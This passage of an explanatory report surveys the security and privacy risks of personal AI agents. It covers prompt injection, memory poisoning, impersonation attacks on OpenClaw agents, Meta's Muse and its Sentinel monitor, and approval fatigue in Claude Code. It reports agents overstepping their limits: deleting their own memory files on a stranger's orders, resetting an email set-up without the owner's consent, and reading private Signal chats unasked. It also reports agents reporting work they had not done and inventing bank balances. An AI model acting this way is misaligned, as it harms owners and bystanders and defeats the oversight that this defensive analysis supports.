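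Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be far off, as the competition shows. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, an average of 324 for each of the 37 scenarios. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, participants should have beaten it in about 80% of scenarios, but they beat it in only 35%. Its weaknesses were concentrated in certain scenarios, although participants also put more effort into some scenarios than others. So some tasks may be much safer or much less safe than the average rate suggests.

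Attackers can also reuse a text that works. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on other models between 44% and 81% of the time. One family of nearly identical texts succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker could test texts on a personal account with the same agent, where every result is visible, and then send the victim only the one that worked. The victim's risk would then be much higher than 0.5%, because that rate reflects how hard it is to find a working attack.

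### Two weeks of trying to mislead live agents

The tests so far mostly gave an agent one task and one piece of hostile text. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues studied agents that ran day and night and exchanged messages with many people. Each OpenClaw agent had an owner, used email and took part in group chats on Discord, a messaging service. The twenty researchers found at least ten significant security breaches in two weeks. They wanted to show which failures were possible, so they did not calculate how often each one happens.

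In many of the attacks, the researchers simply asked for things, without using hidden text. Two agents, Doug and Mira, carried out most of the requests they received from a researcher who wasn't their owner, including listing, creating and transferring files. They did so even when a request had no clear purpose and did nothing for the owner. Another agent, Ash, gave in after a researcher accused it of breaching his privacy and said that time was running out. It sent him a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine.

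The researchers gave an agent called Jarvis a fictional owner and put the owner's bank account number, Social Security number and medical information in ordinary emails. Jarvis refused when someone asked for the Social Security number, but when the person asked for the whole email instead, Jarvis sent it with all of these details. The agent refused because the first question sounded sensitive, and it didn't apply the same caution to the contents of the email.

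A researcher changed his Discord display name to match that of Ash's owner, Chris. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash detected that the account's permanent ID did not match Chris's and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record of the earlier conversation in that channel and accepted him as Chris. It followed his instructions to delete the files that held its memory, character and tool settings, and to give him administrative access.

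The ID number was available in both channels, so software outside the model could have checked it every time. The researchers suggest the weaker fix of putting the owner's ID in the agent's standing instructions. Either fix would work on Discord, but an agent that also receives email and text messages needs a reliable way to identify its owner on each service. After the two weeks ended, a researcher used the same disguise to report an invented emergency involving a fictional man. Ash emailed the false accusation to everyone on its contact list.

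In another case, the agent Ash did serious damage while trying to protect a stranger's secret. A researcher gave Ash a made-up password, asked it to keep the password secret, and later asked it to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After more pressure, it proposed resetting its whole email set-up and went ahead when the researcher agreed, without asking Chris, who owned the account. Ash lost access to its mail, and Chris had to reinstall the software. The reset did not delete the email with the password, which was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

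Some attacks lasted beyond the conversation in which they began. One researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord group and save a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added special days on which agents had to behave in certain ways. Ash followed the new rules, trying to get other agents to shut down and removing people from the group. It also shared the document with another agent without being asked.

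Other attacks exploited the agents' willingness to help. Ash had published the names of six researchers without their consent, and one of them used this to demand larger and larger amends until Ash agreed to leave the server. It stayed only because Chris told it to. Tests by two other researchers used up the owners' resources. In one, two agents kept a conversation going for at least nine days. In the other, about ten emails with large attachments stopped a mail server from working.

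### The attempts that failed

The agents resisted several attacks that looked more technical. A researcher put instructions in encoded text, in a picture and in messages made to look like system settings. The agent recognised each attempt and refused, including more than 14 variations of the false settings. An agent also refused to send email from a forged address, even after the researcher described it as a harmless exercise. Jarvis, which had given away the bank account number, refused to change it in the stored emails.

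Doug and Mira also rejected an email from someone who claimed to be their real owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. But they checked the story by asking the supposedly compromised Discord account, where an impostor could have reassured them if the warning had been true. In a more encouraging case, Doug noticed that the same researcher had asked both agents to move files. Without being told to share information, it warned Mira, which had complied, and they agreed to be more careful.

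In these cases, the agents resisted familiar technical disguises but often gave in to ordinary persuasion. They seemed better at judging whether a request looked harmful than whether the person had the right to make it. Shapira and colleagues observe that agents tend to satisfy whoever speaks most urgently, recently or forcefully. The same problem allows prompt injection, because in both cases the model has to use the text it receives to work out who has authority.

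A few successes and failures can't establish a general rule. Several researchers tried to impersonate the owner before one managed it, so the attacks that failed might have worked with more tries. The agents ran on models from early 2026 and had almost no limits on their tools. A product that takes requests only through its user's app would avoid the simplest of these attacks, but strangers could still reach it through the user's email.

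### When the attack is saved to memory

The constitution attack worked because the agent carried the link from one conversation to the next. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested this danger more systematically. They connected OpenClaw to real accounts on Gmail and the payment service Stripe, and used it with four language models. They planted false information in the agent's stored files or installed a malicious skill. In a later session, they sent a request meant to trigger a harmful action, such as an unauthorised refund.

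Without any planted material, the agent took the harmful action without confirmation in 24.6% of cases on average. A false memory raised this to 74.4%, a malicious skill raised it to 68.3%, and changing the files that describe the agent's character, rules or user raised it to 64.3%. A false memory can make an unusual payment look like the owner's normal practice, so the later request no longer seems suspicious. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most resistant model, but false memories still raised its rate from 10.0% to 44.2%.

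The attackers in this experiment could send prompts directly to the agent, which not every stranger can do. However, the agents accepted between 87.5% and 100% of the false memories, depending on the model.

### Training the model to ignore strangers

Developers can train a model on examples of attacks until it learns to keep working on the user's task. This can make attacks much less successful in settings like those used in training. According to Saban, attacks in Anthropic's own browser test succeeded 49.36% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.29% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Saban's results with skill files suggest that this protection doesn't automatically carry over to other kinds of text.

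Reflection uses a simpler measure that works on a finished model, adding a short policy to its agent's instructions that tells it to treat everything tools return as data rather than instructions. In tests with Reflection's one fixed attack message, the policy reduced the attack success rate on Beam from 3.1% to 0.3% in one set of tasks and from 3.6% to zero in another. For Inkling 1T, a more vulnerable model, the rates fell from 43.4% to 1.1% and from 45.4% to 4.6%.

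The policy had little effect on usefulness. Without an attack, the share of tasks Beam completed fell by 1.0 percentage point in one set and rose by 1.7 in the other. The largest loss for any model was 5.2 points, but several models improved, and a single task in the smaller set was worth about 1.7 points, so much of the variation may be chance. The policy could reduce usefulness more in everyday use, because an agent that ignored all directions in emails and on web pages would miss ones people often want it to follow, such as the restaurant's request to confirm by Thursday.

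Neither method is certain to stop a persistent attacker. Gray Swan tested Beam for Reflection with an automated attacker that made up to 200 attempts per scenario. Individual attempts rarely worked, but the attacker eventually succeeded in most scenarios.

### Filtering what the agent reads

A filter is separate software, often another model, that checks text before the agent acts on it and removes or blocks anything that looks like an attack. Providers can add one without retraining the agent's model, and can update it when a new attack appears.

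The drawback of filtering is false alarms. Saban cites PromptArmor, a filter whose developers report that, on a standard test called AgentDojo, it wrongly flags less than 1% of harmless text and misses less than 1% of attacks. Even a 1% false-alarm rate could be a nuisance in a busy mailbox. If one email in 10,000 contained an attack, the filter would block about 100 genuine emails for every attack it caught. One of them might be the restaurant's message that it had cancelled the booking. Asking the user to review each flagged message would avoid some losses but use up some of the time that delegation saves.

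Attackers can also adjust their text until it gets past the filter. Kurakin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues that tested twelve defences. When the attackers adapted to each defence, their success rate rose from nearly 0% to more than 90%. A filter is still worth having against crude attacks sent to thousands of people, but its score on a fixed test is weak evidence of how well it will work against someone who can practise on it.

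### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

Some designs limit the consequences when a model is fooled. The best known is CaMeL, which divides the work between two models. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that a "privileged" model plans the task using only the user's request, while a "quarantined" model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the plan, tracks where each piece of information came from and checks it against security rules before every tool call.

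For the dinner, the privileged model would write a short program to find a free evening, compare restaurants, book a table and email the guests. The quarantined model would read the restaurants' pages and return only the facts the program needed, such as the price per person. The privileged model would never see the pages. If a page contained a request to send the guest list elsewhere, the program would have no step for doing so. If the attacker got a false email address into one of the facts, a rule could stop the software from sending private information to an address that came from a web page.

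According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks on AgentDojo while letting the agent complete about as many tasks as before. Several newer models resist the test's standard attack without such a design, so the score alone isn't very impressive. But CaMeL relies on software rules that apply however an attack is worded, so it should hold up better as attackers improve, if the rules cover the right cases.

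CaMeL makes an agent less flexible. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points out that the privileged model has to write its program before it sees any tool's output, so it needs an exact description of what every tool returns. Without those descriptions, CaMeL completed too few tasks to be useful. The paper describes writing them as a modest job that developers do only once for each set of tools. That seems fair for a calendar with a fixed format, but a personal agent may also have to use a restaurant website that nobody has described in advance.

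CaMeL also can't tell whether the information on a page is true. If a restaurant advertises dinner for $30 and charges $60, the quarantined model will return $30 and the program will book the dinner. Some requests don't fit the design, such as "Do whatever the landlord asks for in the email." The necessary steps are in the email, which the privileged model isn't allowed to read, so the system must either refuse or let outside text determine what it does.

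Restricting memory involves a similar tradeoff. Wang and colleagues told agents not to change their stored files without the owner's approval, which cut the share of planted changes they accepted from 87% to 5%. But the agents, which had accepted every harmless update before the restriction, now accepted only 0.5% to 13.2% of them, depending on the model. An owner who wanted the agent to remember that they dislike loud restaurants would have to approve the note or keep repeating the preference. A separate safety checklist blocked most attacks that used false memories, but attacks that used malicious skills still succeeded 63.8% of the time, because the skills could run code without the model examining it.

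Providers can also take away one of Willison's three capabilities for part of a task. OpenAI does this when it gives Dots only reading tools for research that nobody requested. One agent could compare restaurants without access to the mailbox, and another could send the invitations without opening any web pages. This would be less convenient for the user, since the first agent couldn't look up Priya's allergy in an old email. An approval prompt before each message is less restrictive, but it helps only if the user reads the message and notices what is wrong with it.

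## What an agent learns about people and where that information goes

An agent can spread private information while doing exactly what its user asked, even if no attacker has tricked it. To arrange a dinner, for example, an agent reads the user's messages, works out facts about the guests and perhaps saves them, passes some of those facts to a restaurant, and leaves data with the company that runs the agent. People can lose control of information about themselves at any of these four stages, including guests who have never used an agent.

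### What the agent reads

A chatbot's information about people comes mostly from what its user types. Someone asking where six people could eat might mention that one guest has a nut allergy, but would have no reason to name her. An agent with access to the user's mailbox can find out about the allergy from a message that the guest, Priya, wrote two years ago. While searching, it may open a dozen of her other messages, including one about her divorce. The user usually gives an agent access to a whole account at once, instead of choosing what to reveal in each message as a chatbot's user does.

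An agent's access can also extend to apps the user never meant to connect. In a Reuters investigation, *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, Paul (2026) describes a Meta employee whose Muse reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal. Signal encrypts messages end to end, so only the devices of the people in a conversation can read them. The employee wrote that she "definitely did not grant it access to other apps" and did not recall being asked.

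Reuters worked with staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on society, to find out how this could happen. The testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on several kinds of device. On an Android phone, it took the text from message notifications. On an Apple laptop, it combined screenshots with the accessibility tools that help people with disabilities operate a computer. Both times Muse bypassed Meta's connectors and used permissions from its initial set-up. iPhones blocked the attempts, according to *META’S NEW AI ASSISTANT UNEXPECTEDLY ACCESSED PRIVATE SIGNAL CHATS* (Uniting Now, 2026).

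Muse can read Signal messages without breaking Signal's encryption. A phone has to decrypt a message to display it, and any software that can read the screen or the notifications can then read the message too. The testers asked Muse for the messages, so their results show what it can access. The employee's post is better evidence that it sometimes reads messages without being asked.

Meta called the cases "isolated incidents" and said that Muse reaches other apps only through permissions people explicitly grant. *'This seems like an extreme privacy violation.'* (Ma, 2026) reports Meta as saying that Android users have to opt in to notification access, and that Mac users have to confirm screen recording and accessibility access a second time in the settings. But another Meta employee reported finding notification access switched on by default. Meta's staff use different versions of Muse from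 the public, which might explain the disagreement. Even someone who opted in may have been thinking of delivery alerts when they approved "notifications", not a sister's private messages. In November, Apple changed its operating system to give people more control over how agents use data, after a magazine columnist accused Muse of reading chats in the Mac's Messages app.

### What it works out and remembers

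Some chatbots also have a memory, but it holds mainly what users tell them. An agent can combine facts from several accounts, which *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls cross-context information aggregation. For example, a calendar might contain an appointment every Tuesday, a mailbox a pharmacy receipt, and a notes folder the address of a support group. Each reveals little, but an agent that reads all three could infer an illness the user has never mentioned to anyone.

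Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* warns that agents will generate new datasets about people. An inference saved to memory is harder to control than the facts behind it. If a user deletes a pharmacy receipt, the agent's note about the illness may remain, and the user can't object to a note they don't know about. Jin and colleagues note that OpenClaw's stored transcripts can also keep sensitive information long after a conversation ends.

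The companies treat a detailed memory as a selling point. Meta says Muse can act on details that a person mentioned only once, and can turn a recipe saved on Instagram into a grocery list. *Zuckerberg’s vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on an essay in which Zuckerberg imagined an assistant that watches him sleep, train and bake with his eight-year-old daughter.

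An agent may also make up personal information. One Meta employee used Muse for weather and tide reports when he went fishing. One day it added that he had $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. He had never discussed banking with it, and he feared that the balances belonged to someone else. A member of Meta's AI team said that built-in prompts designed to engage users between sessions had led the model to make things up, often about uncomfortable topics such as money and security. Meta says it has dealt with the problem. Reuters could not establish whether the figures were real. An invented balance does less harm than a leaked one, unless the agent saves it to memory and relies on it later.

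### Why the setting matters

Deciding what an agent may pass on is harder than making a list of secrets. The most widely used framework is contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. *Say Something Else* (2026) explains that the theory treats privacy as the appropriateness of a flow of information in a particular social setting, and not as secrecy or control. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) lists the five things that define a flow:

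- the sender
- the recipient
- the data subject, meaning the person the information is about
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the conditions under which it moves, such as "in confidence"

A home address belongs in a delivery form because the shop needs it and the customer expects the shop to use it for the delivery. Putting the same address in a group thread gives it to people who don't need it, with no conditions attached. A buyer on Facebook Marketplace often needs the seller's address to collect an item, but should get it only after the seller has agreed to the visit. When Muse gave its user's address to a stranger there, the problem was mainly that this condition had not been met.

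A chatbot shows its reply to the user, who decides whether to pass anything on. An agent can send information to others itself, sometimes in ways that don't look like messages. When it uses a skill written by a stranger, for example, the details in the tool call may go to that stranger's server. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) argues that permission to read information does not include permission to share it. The paper counts a disclosure as proper only if it is appropriate for the recipient and necessary for the task. An agent may give a skill the user's postal address to arrange a delivery, but not to ask for product support.

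Fixed filters handle this badly, because a rule that blocked every address would also prevent deliveries. *Say Something Else* suggests that an agent consider how much information is enough for the purpose. For the dinner, the restaurant needs to know that one guest can't eat nuts, but it doesn't need Priya's name. The invitation doesn't have to mention the allergy, although an agent trying to be helpful might well tell all five guests why it rejected the satay restaurant.

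### How often agents share too much

*AgentCIScope* (2026) tested 12 agents on 936 tasks across email, documents, calendars, WhatsApp and other applications. The agents had to complete each task through tool calls without disclosing more than the setting allowed. In a single run, they leaked information in 32.5% to 94.4% of tasks, depending on the agent. Being good at completing tasks did not guarantee a low leak rate.

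The agents were much more careful with some kinds of information than others. On average, they leaked credit-card details in 17.1% of cases and US Social Security numbers in 29.4%, but booking details in 76.5% and personal preferences in 84.7%. Training probably explains much of this difference, since a card number looks sensitive wherever it appears. A restaurant booking looks harmless, but it reveals where someone will be on Friday evening and that their home may be empty. Calendars had the highest leakage rate of any source, and WhatsApp had the highest of any destination. An agent arranging a dinner would use both, which is discouraging for people who want help with their social lives.

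The test concentrates on situations in which an agent can disclose too much. Many errands offer little opportunity for that, so these percentages do not mean that a third or more of all ordinary errands leak private information.

Running each task five times raised the leakage rate by 4 to 19 percentage points. If leaks happened at random, an agent that leaked 32.5% of the time would leak at least once in five runs on about 86% of tasks (1 − 0.675^5). Even a 19-point increase would raise its rate to only about 52%. The agents therefore seem to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. This should make the failures easier for developers to find and fix, but telling an agent to try again is unlikely to help.

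Another benchmark, *CI-Work* (2026), covers office work. As *PrivacyFlow* describes it, the agent retrieves a mixture of essential and sensitive entries and has to send a recipient the essential ones while withholding the sensitive ones. An agent that protects privacy by sending nothing therefore fails the task.

Both benchmarks test tasks separately, so they may miss leaks that depend on memory. *PrivacyFlow* found no existing benchmark that followed one agent through a series of tasks in a changing environment. An agent might learn about an illness in January while rescheduling an appointment, then mention it in March when a colleague asks why the user can't travel. Each task might look fine on its own, because the agent had good reason to read about the illness and to answer the colleague.

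### People who never agreed

When a user connects a mailbox, the agent can read messages from friends, relatives and colleagues, and perhaps from patients if the user is a doctor. None of these people sees a consent screen. Even if the user's sister chooses an encrypted service such as Signal, the encryption does not protect her messages from an agent that can read them on the user's phone.

To share a friend's message with a chatbot, a user has to pick it and paste it in, which gives them a moment to consider whether the friend would mind. An agent can go through years of correspondence without anyone deciding whether to share each message.

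With Muse, too, the user controls the settings. Krištopaitytė (2026) writes in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* that people whose details end up in Muse's memory cannot opt out, and that Meta's 3.9 billion users could add to that memory. That number is an upper limit because it counts people on all of Meta's services, and far fewer use Muse. But one person may appear in the mailboxes of many Muse users, so the agent can affect far more people than have signed up for it.

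Nobody has ever controlled what happens to a letter after posting it. The recipient could show it to a spouse or have a secretary file it. An agent differs from a secretary mainly in how thoroughly it reads, how well it remembers, and whose computers store what it learns. A secretary might forget Priya's divorce by the following week, and would not normally leave a searchable note about it with a technology company.

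Children are in an even weaker position because their parents' accounts may contain school reports and medical letters. Ma reports that one Meta employee was surprised when Muse asked about parental control over access to their child's data.

### What Meta promises about Muse

A chatbot's provider receives the conversation, while an agent's provider may also hold the contents of connected accounts, the logins, the agent's memory and a record of everything it did. Muse keeps this material on the user's virtual machine, but Sheasha (2026) explains in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that Muse sends "limited data" out for inference (running the language model) and telemetry (technical reports on how the service is working). This data can still be very private, since a model can't summarise a medical letter without receiving its text.

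Axios reports that Meta can train on what people ask its models by default, although they can turn this off. The Rundown AI's *Meta introduces Muse as personal AI agents face growing competition* adds that Meta trains on sanitised interaction records and can access users' data when necessary to operate, secure or support the service. The table compares Meta's main promises with what someone outside the company could check.

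| Subject | What Meta says | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Meta may train on sanitised records unless the user opts out | Whether the setting exists, but not which records Meta uses |
| Advertising | Muse does not share conversations or data in the VM with Meta's ad systems | Whether test accounts receive suspicious ads, though their absence would prove little |
| Staff access | Meta can access data to operate, secure or support the service | Almost nothing without Meta's internal logs |
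| Deletion | Users can tell Muse to "forget" specific things | Whether Muse still mentions them, but not whether copies remain |
| Separation | No one else's agent can reach a user's VM | Whether an attack succeeds |

Only the last promise gets much independent testing. Meta has opened its bug bounty programme for Muse to everyone and pays up to $300,000 for a valid report, which gives skilled people a good reason to look for ways into a VM. Meta doesn't pay them to find out whether its staff read too much, and they couldn't check that anyway.

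The advertising promise breaks with Meta's recent practice. EPIC (2025), a US privacy group, published a letter in which 36 organisations asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to suspend Meta's plan to personalise ads using people's conversations with its AI chatbots, which Meta had said would start on December 16, 2025. Less than nine months after that date, Meta launched Muse with the opposite policy. Fried (2026), in *Meta's new motto*, calls the emphasis on privacy a major shift for a company built on extensive use of customer data.

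The promise covers conversations and data in the VM, which leaves a gap. Many shops report their customers' purchases to Meta to measure whether ads work. If Muse orders a pram, the shop might report the sale as it would any other, and the user could start seeing ads for baby clothes even though Muse shared nothing. Muse has no advertising, but Axios reports that Meta is exploring ways to make money from commerce.

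### What OpenAI promises about Dots

OpenAI has tried to make privacy a reason to choose its agent, Dots, over Meta's Muse. Le Fil IA's *Les créateurs d'agents IA promettent de protéger la vie privée* (2026), a French summary of an October article in The Verge, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised a new standard of privacy in frontier AI when he unveiled Dots. The company made thinly veiled digs at Muse throughout the day. Zuckerberg had made much the same pitch weeks earlier, saying Meta had designed Muse for privacy and security from the start and presenting it as a safer alternative to OpenClaw. The Verge asked in its headline whether either company would deliver.

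The terms of the earlier ChatGPT agent covered how users' data was handled, although Dots may have different terms. Privacy International found that ChatGPT's memory, if the user had switched it on, could store some of the data that came through connectors. Training on users' data was on by default for individuals and off for business and student accounts. Users could delete single memories, suspend memory, clear browsing data and opt out of training. OpenAI said it did not collect what users typed, such as passwords, while they were controlling the agent's browser themselves.

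Privacy International objects to the default, arguing that training should be opt-in for everyone and that users should not need a guide to find the control. The default matters a great deal for an agent, because a user who never opens the settings may be making the choice for everyone whose messages are in their mailbox.

The *Privacy* page of Mistral, a French company, states that its assistant fetches data from connectors only when it needs it, and does not store it permanently or train on it. Mistral may still train on the conversations of free users who don't opt out. This could leave it unclear whether Mistral may train on a friend's email that the assistant quotes in a reply, since the email then becomes part of the conversation.

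### A key that only the user holds

Meta's strongest promise is for a version of Muse called Confidential VM. Meta would encrypt the whole machine, including the user's data and conversations, with a key that only the user holds, so that "not even Meta can access it". In September, the company said it would introduce this version later in the year. It is unclear whether any users have it yet.

Users currently have to trust Meta to follow its own rules on staff access. If the stored data were encrypted with a key that Meta doesn't have, the company couldn't read it, even if an employee wanted to or a court ordered it to. Encryption easily protects data in storage, but a language model has to work on readable text. If that text is sent from the encrypted machine to an ordinary server, Meta could read it there. To keep the promise of privacy, Meta would also have to run the model on hardware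 that hides the text from its operator, and give outside experts a way to confirm this.

The key would protect information only from the provider. It would not stop Muse from telling a buyer where its user lives, and the restaurant would still receive the same details. A user who lost the key might also lose everything the agent had stored.

### The argument over whether agents can be private

Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, thinks the problem is the basic design of agents. *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'* (Constantin, 2026) reports her warning that agents such as Microsoft's Copilot amount to a backdoor to private data. Five months later, the Reuters test illustrated her argument when an agent read messages even though Signal's encryption worked as intended. Signal competes with Meta's WhatsApp, so it has a commercial interest in the dispute,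 but its staff ran the test with Reuters and AI Now.

Privacy International worries more about incentives. It argues that agents become more useful as they get more data, so companies will be tempted to make sharing easier, and the stored data will attract advertisers and governments. EPIC's *Meta's Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing* criticizes Muse over Meta's mass data collection.

Zuckerberg argues that companies already have good reasons to build safe products, because they need consumers' trust and want to avoid legal trouble. The rivalry between Meta and OpenAI offers some support for this, since both now advertise privacy. But competition works best on qualities that customers can see. Users might never find out that an agent had stored too much information, though they would soon notice if it kept forgetting things. Bystanders have even less influence because they aren't customers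 who can switch to another product.

Agents might also help people protect their privacy. Xu and Li (2026), in *From Fragmentation to Integration*, interviewed 12 people about managing their personal data across many apps, then showed 116 Americans storyboards of nine imaginary privacy agents. The favourites all dealt with information that people had already shared. One would check from time to time whether the user's preferences had changed, then adjust old posts and other data to match. Participants trusted the AI's accuracy more than their own efforts, but they had only seen storyboards, not used software that could make mistakes such as deleting the wrong photographs. An agent that managed someone's old posts and data would also need access to nearly all their accounts, so the user would have to trust the agent's provider as well.

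### How data-protection law applies

European law already contains much of what contextual integrity recommends. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of information about identifiable people in the European Union, and the United Kingdom has a similar law. Both laws matter for Dots, which OpenAI now offers in the EU and the UK. Meta launched Muse in the United States, where the FTC can act against companies that deceive customers about privacy.

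The GDPR's purpose limitation rule requires organisations to collect personal data for specific purposes and not use it in ways incompatible with them. Booking a suitable restaurant is a specific purpose for looking up Priya's allergy. "Helping the user" is so broad that it would permit almost anything. Training a future model is a different purpose that needs its own justification. *The Claws in Plain Sight* includes this rule in its definition of a privacy violation.

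The same definition includes data minimisation, which limits an organisation to the data it needs for its purpose. Agents have trouble following this rule because an agent often can't tell which message mentions the allergy until it has read several. A provider could still do a lot to comply, for example by having a search tool return only the relevant sentence, or by deleting the other messages from the agent's history when the errand ends. OpenAI (2026) held one session on data minimisation and another on agents and privacy preferences at a privacy hackathon, and argued in its report that Europe's legal rules need practical technical mechanisms to go with them.

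Most duties under the GDPR fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The law exempts purely personal and household activities, such as planning a dinner, but the exemption does not extend to companies that supply the tools. When a provider trains models on users' data, it decides the purpose itself, so it is the controller for that use. Responsibility for what an agent does while planning the dinner is less clear, because the user chose the purpose, the model selected which messages to open, and the provider designed the system that made the selection. A doctor who connects a clinic's mailbox to an agent can't rely on the household exemption. The clinic would need a legal basis for letting the agent read patients' messages, and the law gives health data extra protection.

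The GDPR also gives rights to bystanders. Priya could ask a provider what it holds about her and, in many cases, have it deleted. The provider would then have to search for her in other people's mailboxes and agent memories, and its answer might reveal what her friends had written about her. Encrypting the data with a key that only the user holds best protects users from the provider, but it also prevents the provider from searching the data for Priya, so the provider could be unable to honour her rights.

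A separate rule restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. It would not cover an agent's choice of restaurant, but it could well apply if a letting agency let an agent read applications and reject tenants. The UK relaxed its version of the rule in 2025, but people can still contest such a decision and ask for a human to intervene. An agency could avoid the rule by having an employee approve each rejection, but only if the employee really considered the application. Clicking "approve" on whatever the agent proposes does not count as meaningful human involvement.

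## How permissions, approvals and records keep the user in charge

Before a task, the user can limit what an agent is able to do. While the agent works, the user can approve or refuse particular actions, or stop it. Afterwards, the user can check a record of what it did and undo some of the results. Approvals are the most visible of these controls because they interrupt the user, but people who see many of them tend to stop reading them.

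### Limits set before the task

A limit works even if the agent makes a mistake or obeys an attacker, because other software blocks the request, as with the read-only calendar token. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes finer limits in Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. A user can let it read the files in a folder, read and change them, or read and change them but not delete any. A mailbox connector that blocked deletion in the same way would have protected Summer Yue's inbox.

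Limits on an agent's permissions don't prevent misuse of the permissions it has. Cowork can send data only to approved internet addresses, including Anthropic's own, which the agent needs to run. An outsider reported an attack in which a file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The software that checked the traffic let the upload through because it checked only the address, which was approved. Anthropic now blocks requests that carry a key other than the user's.

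Spending caps have similar gaps. If software checks each purchase separately against a $300 limit, an agent can spend $400 in two purchases of $200. A cap on the running total would prevent this, but it would not have counted the restaurant tip, which the user pays at the table. A $290 purchase would also be within the limit whether or not it was sensible.

### Approvals, and what comes before them

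Approval prompts suit decisions that depend on the details. A user may be happy for an agent to send email in general but not to send this message to this person. A prompt that shows the recipient and the text gives the user a chance to catch a wrong recipient or a careless phrase.

Harm can happen before the approval prompt appears. Anthropic received reports of three flaws that allowed this in Claude Code, its agent for programmers. In the simplest case, a programmer downloaded a project that contained a settings file written by an attacker. When Claude Code started, it read the file and ran the attacker's commands before asking whether the programmer trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making the program wait for the answer.

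An approval prompt also gives little protection if someone has deceived the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed a colleague a ready-made request to paste into Claude Code. The request mixed ordinary set-up steps with an instruction to read a file of login credentials and send the contents to an outside address. The colleague ran it. When Anthropic repeated the request 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times. The instruction looked authorised because it came from the user, and a user who trusted the email might well have approved each step. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network traffic would reliably have stopped the leak.

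### Stopping, checking and undoing

A stop control is useful when an agent visibly goes off course, but it has to work from wherever the user is. Yue had to run to her computer because she couldn't stop the agent from her phone. The control should also cut off the agent's tools directly, because the model may not follow an instruction to stop. Even a good stop control is too slow to stop a single email, and it depends on the user noticing the problem. Frequent users expect the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice.

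A record helps with problems that nobody noticed at the time. Muse's record also includes planned actions, so a user can stop one before it happens. Records are more reliable if the software that runs the tools writes them, because agents sometimes report work they haven't done.

Even an accurate record may not reveal an attack. Anthropic points out that if hostile text leads an agent to send out private data, the log shows a successful, authorised request. The user would see that the agent had emailed someone, but not that a stranger's web page had prompted the email. A log of what the agent read just before each action would help, though few people would have time to read it.

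A reasonable rule for designers is that an agent should ask before doing something the user can't undo. It can rearrange a draft freely, since the user can often restore a file, but it should wait for approval before emailing five guests, since the user can't recall the message.

### How Muse checks its own agent

Each Muse user's agent runs on its own virtual machine and, according to Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, works with surrogate tokens in place of real passwords and payment details. *Security*, a documentation page for virtual machines from Deno, a different company, explains how such a substitution can work. The agent sees only a placeholder, and software outside its machine swaps in the real secret when a request leaves for an approved address. An attacker who persuades the agent to reveal a password then gets only the placeholder, but the agent can still log in and do harm.

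The last check is a second agent called the Sentinel, which runs separately from Muse on the same virtual machine. According to Meta, nothing Muse does reaches the internet without the Sentinel's approval. The Sentinel can allow an action, block it or refer it to the user. If Muse were arranging the dinner, the Sentinel might let it open restaurants' web pages, show the user the invitations before they went out, and block an attempt to post the guest list on an unknown site.

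Meta separated the two because an agent can undermine a check that it controls. For example, an OpenClaw agent can edit its own instruction files, so it could delete a spending rule stored there. Microsoft argues more generally that a control within an agent's reach is "just one tool call away from being bypassed". Asking an agent to check itself is also a problem because, if a web page has misled the model, that page is still in its context when it reviews its own action. A separate checker can decide without reading the page.

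The Sentinel is also an agent, so it can make mistakes too. It did not stop Muse from giving its user's address to a stranger on Facebook Marketplace. Meta describes the Sentinel as a check on what Muse sends to the internet, so it may not have examined the messages in two other reported failures. AppleInsider's *Meta Muse AI reportedly read Mac Messages without consent* (2026) describes Muse copying messages from a Mac to its own cloud machine even after the user had told it not to. Paul reports that Meta employees who used Muse received messages from it about a childcare request they hadn't made and products they hadn't ordered.

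The cases Reuters reported may be as isolated as Meta says, since the app has had more than 10 million downloads, but a handful of employees' posts can't show how often such cases happen.

Dots also need approval for purchases, but when they do research unasked, OpenAI restricts them to read-only tools. This fixed limit doesn't require a second agent to judge the action or the user to approve it, though it would be too strict for an errand that involves writing to people.

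### Why people stop reading approval prompts

When Anthropic launched Claude Code, the agent could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Approval fatigue, the habit of confirming without reading, appeared within weeks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of the prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97% by August 2026.

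A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one request in 100 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced the text of one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

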